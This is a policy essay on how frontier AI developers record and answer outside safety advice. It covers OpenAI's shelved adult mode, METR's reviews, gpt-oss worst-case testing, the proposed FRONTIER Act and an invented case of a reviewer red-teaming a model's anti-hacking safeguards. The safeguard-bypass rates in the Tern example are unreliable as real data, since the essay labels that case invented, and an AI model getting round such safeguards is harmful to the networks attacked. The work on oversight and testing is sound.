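On 14 October 2025 OpenAI announced a council of outside specialists in mental health, child development and technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) said the council would advise the company and help define healthy interactions with AI "for all ages", but added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults.

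The council reportedly discussed the plan in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal disclosed the meeting in March, and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026) summarises the Journal's report. All eight members warned that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly get access. One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot.

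It is unclear whether the members voted. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* mentions a unanimous vote in its summary, but its main text says only that members unanimously "pushed back". It is also unclear whether they wanted OpenAI to cancel the feature, delay it or add safeguards. A written recommendation would have made both points clear.

According to the same report, OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead despite the members' concerns. The company has not published a written answer to them, if it gave one. Altman had defended the idea in October, saying that OpenAI should treat adults like adults and was not "the elected moral police of the world". This is a respectable reply to the worry about dependence, because psychologists have no special authority on how much to value adults' freedom. It does not answer the worry about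 minors, which depends on how well the company can tell users' ages.

The evidence that OpenAI could reliably identify minors was poor. At one point, its system reportedly mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million people, though not all of them would have looked for erotic chats. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

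OpenAI had postponed the launch more than once by the time the Journal's story appeared. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely, as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) recounts. Much of this account comes from people the newspapers did not name.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The council advises, and OpenAI decides | OpenAI |
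| All the members objected in January | The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources |
| OpenAI told the council it would proceed | The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources |
| The delay in early March made room for work that mattered to more users | OpenAI |
| Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" and a risk to the company's reputation | Two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times |
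| OpenAI will study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides | OpenAI |

The council may have influenced the reversal, since the research OpenAI promised is about the harm the council's members had described. But other pressures were at least as strong. The Next Web reports that engineers struggled to stop the models producing illegal sexual content, that employees questioned whether the project fitted OpenAI's mission, and that the company faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. It also says the investors' objection may have been decisive. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* attributes the decision to investors and internal teams and does not mention the council.

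OpenAI therefore seems to have intended to overrule the advice but never did. In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained.

OpenAI was much more open about advice it had followed. When it introduced the council, OpenAI described how individual members had helped it choose which parental controls to build first and word its alerts to parents. The public learned of the members' objection to adult mode from a newspaper two months after they raised it.

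### What an outsider can reconstruct

| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 | METR's reviews | Adult mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the adviser said | A vague impression, in OpenAI's words | The recommendation | Full reviews | The main objections, secondhand |
| Why the company acted as it did | Explained a week after launch | Explained on the day of release | Explained for some points | Reasons for delay, but no published reply to the council |
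| Who made the decision | Unknown | Unknown | Named authors, for the pilot | Unknown, though Altman announced the plan |
| What the adviser thought of the answer | Unknown | Unknown | Published | Unknown |
| How it became public | OpenAI, after users complained | Anthropic, in the system card | Anthropic and METR, by arrangement | The press |
| Was it an override? | In substance, though of a vague warning | No, if the correction worked | No, for any release | Intended but not carried out |

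METR's reviews left the best record, mainly because METR could publish its own account and compare two versions of each report. The Claude Opus 4 case left the second-best. Outsiders have less information about the advice on adult mode than about almost any FDA committee vote, even though the advisers were prominent and apparently unanimous.

Companies could fill most of the gaps in the table with little effort. OpenAI could publish the council's advice and a short reply, much as Meta answers its Oversight Board, without giving the council any power over its products.

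These four cases cannot show how often AI developers reject advice, because the developers' advisers, unlike the FDA's committees, do not vote in public. Outsiders mostly hear of a warning when a product fails publicly, when the company has a good answer, when the two sides agreed in advance to publish, or when somebody talks to a reporter. When a company launches a product over its advisers' objections and nothing visibly goes wrong, there may be no public record of the objections.

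This selection of cases probably makes developers look more responsive than they are. OpenAI withdrew one product and shelved another, Anthropic released a different version of its model, and METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions. No company in these four cases heard a clear recommendation against a release, rejected it, and stood by that choice. Such cases may be rare, or they may be the ones that companies have least reason to disclose.

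Decisions in the other direction are also missing. If a developer held back a model that its advisers considered safe, outsiders would have no product to ask about.

Confidentiality agreements widen the gap. Anthropic allowed METR to mention its reviews while they were still in progress. A reviewer without that permission might not even be able to disclose that it had given advice.

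## A procedure for frontier AI release decisions

An AI developer could easily copy the documents that other organisations use to record an override, but would find it harder to copy the outside pressure, such as the courts' power over the EPA, that made people take those documents seriously. The developer needs a substitute for each kind of pressure, and each substitute has to work within days.

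### What each mechanism needs

| Mechanism | What made it work elsewhere | Do AI developers have this? | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | Judges could reject the EPA's reasons | No court reviews a release | A board committee can return weak reasons before the release |
| Dissent record | A statute stops FDA managers from altering a finished review | No, and staff may own shares that gain from a launch | Everyone who worked on the decision signs a short statement, which goes to the board unedited |
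| Board minute | Shareholders could obtain it and sue | Partly, but executives usually decide on releases, so there may be nothing to minute | Every override goes to the board or its safety committee for a vote |
| Tracked reply | An independent office kept the list and reported to Congress | No, the developer keeps any list itself | The reviewer keeps the list and labels each answer |
| Second round | A statute made the Secretary answer again | Only if a contract provides for it | The reviewer replies within two days, and the company answers the next day |
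| Publication | EU law made the medicines agency include dissents in its opinions | Partly, but no rule covers rejected advice | The advice and the answer appear with the model, without the attack methods |

The board is the natural substitute for a court. OpenAI's board can already reverse a release, and Williams and Freund suggest in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could require its board to approve models above a certain level of capability before deployment. They expect this to be a relatively small burden. Directors are a weaker check than judges because they share the company's interest in selling the product, but they can act before the release.

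OpenAI has already tried the tracked reply with its August 2025 release of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, it asked outside reviewers to criticise its tests of how dangerous a malicious user could make the larger model. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI writes on its external testing page that it recorded which of the reviewers' suggestions it adopted and explained why it did not adopt the others, which is more than its policy requires.

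However, OpenAI had decided in advance what the reviewers could recommend. Suggestions had to concern additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days, which is an understandable limit. Advice to keep the weights private would have been out of scope, so the list of answers cannot show whether any reviewer would have given it.

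### What is different about AI releases

METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments took about three to ten weeks each. Leading developers now release models weeks apart, so a review that begins when a model is finished may end after the developer has released the next one.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. An outside assessor, SecureBio, compared gpt-oss with the strongest open model of the time on tasks relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that after this comparison, two newer open models became competitive with the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately trained to be dangerous. Those models made releasing gpt-oss look less risky by comparison, but a new attack technique could just as quickly make an old review too reassuring.

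*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors study governance, safety culture and other things that change slowly at regular intervals, and review new releases and serious incidents as they happen. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically if one stopped being true. A reviewer who already knows a company's safeguards needs to test only what has changed, so it is realistic to expect advice within days.

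Staged releases also give the reviewer and the company time to finish their exchange. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both started releasing models to selected partners first. During that stage, the company can still withdraw the model from everyone who has it.

Employees may use a model long before the public does, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without leaving the company. A developer should therefore ask for advice before wide internal use and again before release, and record the two answers separately.

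A developer cannot release model weights on a trial basis, because it cannot recall them once they are published. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI addressed this problem with gpt-oss. OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, then compared the results with other open and closed models. A developer that plans to publish weights should finish this kind of test and the second round with its adviser before it releases anything.

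A reviewer who gets past a safeguard can normally publish the failure rate, the kind of harm and the recommendation, and withhold the method until the developer has blocked it. Some findings may be too sensitive to publish even without the method. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, has never run an examination whose results were a national security asset. Tests of an AI model might produce such results.

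Reviewers also depend on the company they review. Developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence a review's timing, scope and publication. A reviewer who hopes to see the next model has a reason to criticise the current one less harshly. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for favourable auditors. Until such terms exist, a reviewer can at least list in its report everything it asked for and did not get.

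### Who could check the company

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an outsider check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They set out three levels of ambition for these reviews and think leading developers could manage either of the first two now.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
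|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
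| Does work wait for fixes? | No | Some of it, until the company complies in a few key areas | Some of it, until the company complies in more areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

Outsiders would learn nothing about overrides from the minimalist version, because the frameworks allow overrides. In the more ambitious version, the company could still choose which findings it agrees with before it delays anything, so it could overrule the reviewer without saying so.

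If the framework required a written answer to every recommendation, a compliance reviewer who knew very little about AI could easily check that each answer existed and came before the release. Homewood and colleagues also recommend replacing optional clauses, such as one saying the company "may" consult experts, with conditions that trigger the consultation. This would help a great deal, because a reviewer can't check compliance with a clause that makes consultation optional.

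The kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe goes further, because the auditor also judges whether the company's claims are true and its practices good enough. They set out four levels of assurance, of which the top two are not yet feasible. The lowest matches the best current practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Audits would cover how a company makes safety decisions, so an auditor could ask for the file on a rejected recommendation. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and a second round should follow the same rule.

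One objection is that developers may fund their own evaluators. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this with companies paying agencies to rate their bonds, an arrangement that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore other ways of paying evaluators. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

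Another objection is that most of these institutions do not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, which specifies how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it does the measurements, thresholds and assessors the rules would depend on.

An internal audit team could keep the register of recommendations and follow up on them after the outside reviewer has left. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for a team that evaluates risk management and reports to the board. Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction and that senior managers can capture it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers how a company could staff such a team to balance independence against the security of the company's information.

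Accident investigators could help with follow-up too. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers decide beforehand what counts as an incident and notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one. The agency would contain the incident and then strengthen defences against the next. StateScoop reports on a smaller-scale framework under which companies in Utah's "sandbox", a state programme for trying out AI, would pledge to publish investigation findings, much as the NTSB does.

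An investigator can establish whether a rejected warning contributed to an accident, but a reckless release that does no visible harm leaves no accident to investigate. Incident analysis in AI safety is also at an early stage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which warns that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself.

### A bill with a second round

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, would turn part of this into law. It would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a government-licensed assessor. The assessor would report at least every six months, and each report would start an exchange much like the nuclear safety board's but far quicker.

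| Deadline | Who acts | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The assessor | Sends the report to the developer and the government at the same time |
| Within 14 days | The developer | Describes what it has done or will do to carry out the recommended corrections |
| 7 days after that | The assessor | Gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 30 days from the start | The developer | Sends the government a summary with the assessor's opinion, and publishes the original report with redactions |

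The assessor would also have a right to timely access and would have to describe any material limit on it. If officials thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could read the full text and decide. Assessors would have a good reason to write clear warnings, because an assessor could lose its licence if a model it verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

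The bill has three gaps. The developer must describe what it will do but need not explain why it refuses to do the rest. The public gets the assessor's report but has no right to see the developer's answer or the assessor's opinion of that answer. Because reports follow their own timetable, a model can go on sale before the assessor and developer have begun their exchange about it. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by emergency order, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

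In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants federal law to set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework, so that a company cannot satisfy its auditors by promising very little.

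The FRONTIER Act has been pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July (LegiScan, 2026). *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

### An invented release

In this invented example, a company plans to release a model called Tern, with safeguards meant to make it refuse to help people break into computer networks. Larkfield, an external reviewer, tests the safeguards.

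On 2 March, Larkfield advised the chief executive not to release Tern outside the company until its safeguards failed in fewer than 1% of attempts, shown by no more than 4 failures in 1,000 new attempts. The safeguards had failed in 32 of 400 attempts (8%), the true rate was probably between 5.5% and 11%, and one failure could contribute to a serious break-in at a hospital or a bank. The company strengthened the safeguards, which then failed in 12 of Larkfield's 400 new attempts (3%), though the true rate could be as high as 5.2%. On 10 March, the chief executive accepted the 1% condition for a general release but rejected it for 200 organisations whose identity and purpose the company had checked. The chief executive accepted Larkfield's measurements but tolerated more risk, because these customers wanted Tern to find flaws in their own networks and reaching 1% would take five more weeks.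 The company would suspend an account after three refused requests, which it estimated would give an attacker about a 9% chance of success before suspension. It expected attackers to take over about 10 of the 200 accounts and about one of them to succeed, with the victims of the break-in bearing the harm. It would withdraw Tern within 24 hours if Tern contributed to a confirmed break-in, or if more than 20 of 400 attempts succeeded in a monthly retest. R. Amadi, a safeguards engineer, dissented that day and favoured waiting the five weeks, because the company had never measured how often attackers take over checked accounts and the figure of 10 was a guess. On 12 March, Larkfield maintained its advice and objected that the 9% figure assumed random failures. Nine of the 12 failures came from one method, which worked 18 times when Larkfield repeated it 20 times, so an attacker who knew it would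 almost certainly succeed before suspension. On 13 March, the chief executive agreed, withdrew the 9% figure and reduced the release to 40 organisations, which lowered the expected number of successful attackers from about 10 to about 2 if they all knew the method. The chief executive still rejected the 1% condition for those 40, and the board's safety committee approved the decision that day by 4 votes to 1. On 16 March, the company released Tern to the 40 organisations and published a summary of the advice, the current failure rate and its decision, along with Larkfield's and Amadi's statements. It withheld the methods that defeated the safeguards, and Larkfield agreed that this did not change the meaning of its advice. On 14 June, the head of internal audit reported one known successful misuse, on 2 April, when someone with a stolen password used the method Larkfield had described. Staff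 closed the account within an hour and found no break-in. On 20 April, Larkfield counted 3 failures in 1,000 attempts, which met its condition, and general release followed, but the auditor did not know how many stolen accounts had gone unnoticed.

The second round took three days. It did not change the disposition, but it exposed a mistake in the company's reasoning and cut the expected number of successful attackers from about ten to two. The company may still have been wrong to release. The chief executive never estimated how much the 40 customers gained from having Tern five weeks early, so a reader cannot tell whether that benefit justified the two expected successful attackers. The 90-day check does not settle this either, because a single misuse without damage is consistent with what both sides expected.

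The example also shows why a failure rate is not enough on its own. If failures were random and attempts were unlimited, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 23 attempts at a 3% failure rate, and within 69 attempts at 1%. Meeting Larkfield's condition would slow a persistent attacker but not stop one. Larkfield should probably have recommended a limit on attempts as well.

If the company had planned to publish Tern's weights, almost none of its answer would have worked. The company could not have checked the users, suspended accounts, improved the safeguards later or withdrawn the model, and users could have trained the safeguards away. It would have had to accept the recommendation or show that Tern was acceptably safe without safeguards, which is roughly what Wallace and colleagues set out to test for gpt-oss.

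### A light version and a legal one

One company could adopt this procedure tomorrow by adding it to its safety framework. A law could make every large developer follow it.

| | Light version | Version backed by law |
|---|---|---|
| When the company must seek advice | Before wide internal use, public release and publication of weights, as its policy lists | At the same stages, as regulations define them |
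| Who picks the reviewer | The board or an independent trust | The regulator, from a list of licensed reviewers |
| Deadlines | Two days for the reply and one for the final answer | The same, with fines for missing them |
| Does the release wait? | Yes, unless the board records an emergency | Yes, with no exception for published weights |
| Who can reject weak reasons | The board's safety committee | The regulator |
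| Who sees the full record | The board, the reviewer and internal auditors | The same people and the regulator |

The legal version in the table is stricter than the FRONTIER Act, under which the developer would hire its own assessor and a release would not have to wait.

The light version would cost little money. A handful of people could write the Tern record in two or three days. The company would also pay the reviewer, and Homewood and colleagues note that such fees usually grow with the time a review takes. The larger cost is the business a company may lose if it waits and publishes its reviewer's objections while a rival does neither. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios reported that both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings. A company under that pressure can probably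 accept a three-day exchange, but a five-week delay is much harder.

A law would spread this cost across competitors but would need public money and enough qualified assessors. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a draft of the bill would have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year to set standards and build and oversee the auditing programme. Developers would also pay their assessors. With too few assessors, developers would wait for reviews or get hurried ones.

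### How companies could cheat

The easiest way to cheat the procedure is to choose lenient advisers. In the light version, the board should appoint reviewers for fixed terms and publish how often each has advised against a release. A record with no objections would be a good reason to ask whether a reviewer is lenient, though it would not prove it. In a legal version where developers hire their own assessors, lenient firms would tend to win the most work, which is the main argument for letting the regulator assign assessors.

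A company can also avoid unfavourable written advice by sounding out a reviewer informally and commissioning a written opinion only if it expects a favourable answer. The register should therefore begin with the first contact and include cancelled reviews. A company could also call a large release a "preview" or a "test". Under the FRONTIER Act, giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, and a broad testing programme might fit that description. A limit on the number of users that applies whatever the company calls the release would be harder to evade.

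Numerical conditions give a company a reason to repeat a test until it passes. Suppose Tern's true failure rate were 2%. A test of 400 attempts would show a rate below 1% about 4% of the time. If the company ran ten such tests and reported only the best, it would have about a one-in-three chance of passing. The reviewer should fix the number of attempts beforehand and report every test. Larkfield's condition of no more than 4 failures in 1,000 is safer, because a model with a 2% failure rate would almost never meet it.

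Companies can also accept advice in name only, as the Department of Energy did, but this is harder if the reviewer labels each answer.

Reviewers can cheat too, by advising delay every time so that nobody can blame them for an accident. The licensing clause in the FRONTIER Act might encourage this, since a warning protects the assessor's licence and has no downside for the assessor. Reviewers should therefore state how likely they think the harm is, which Larkfield did not do. The 90-day check should compare their estimates with what happened as carefully as it compares the company's.
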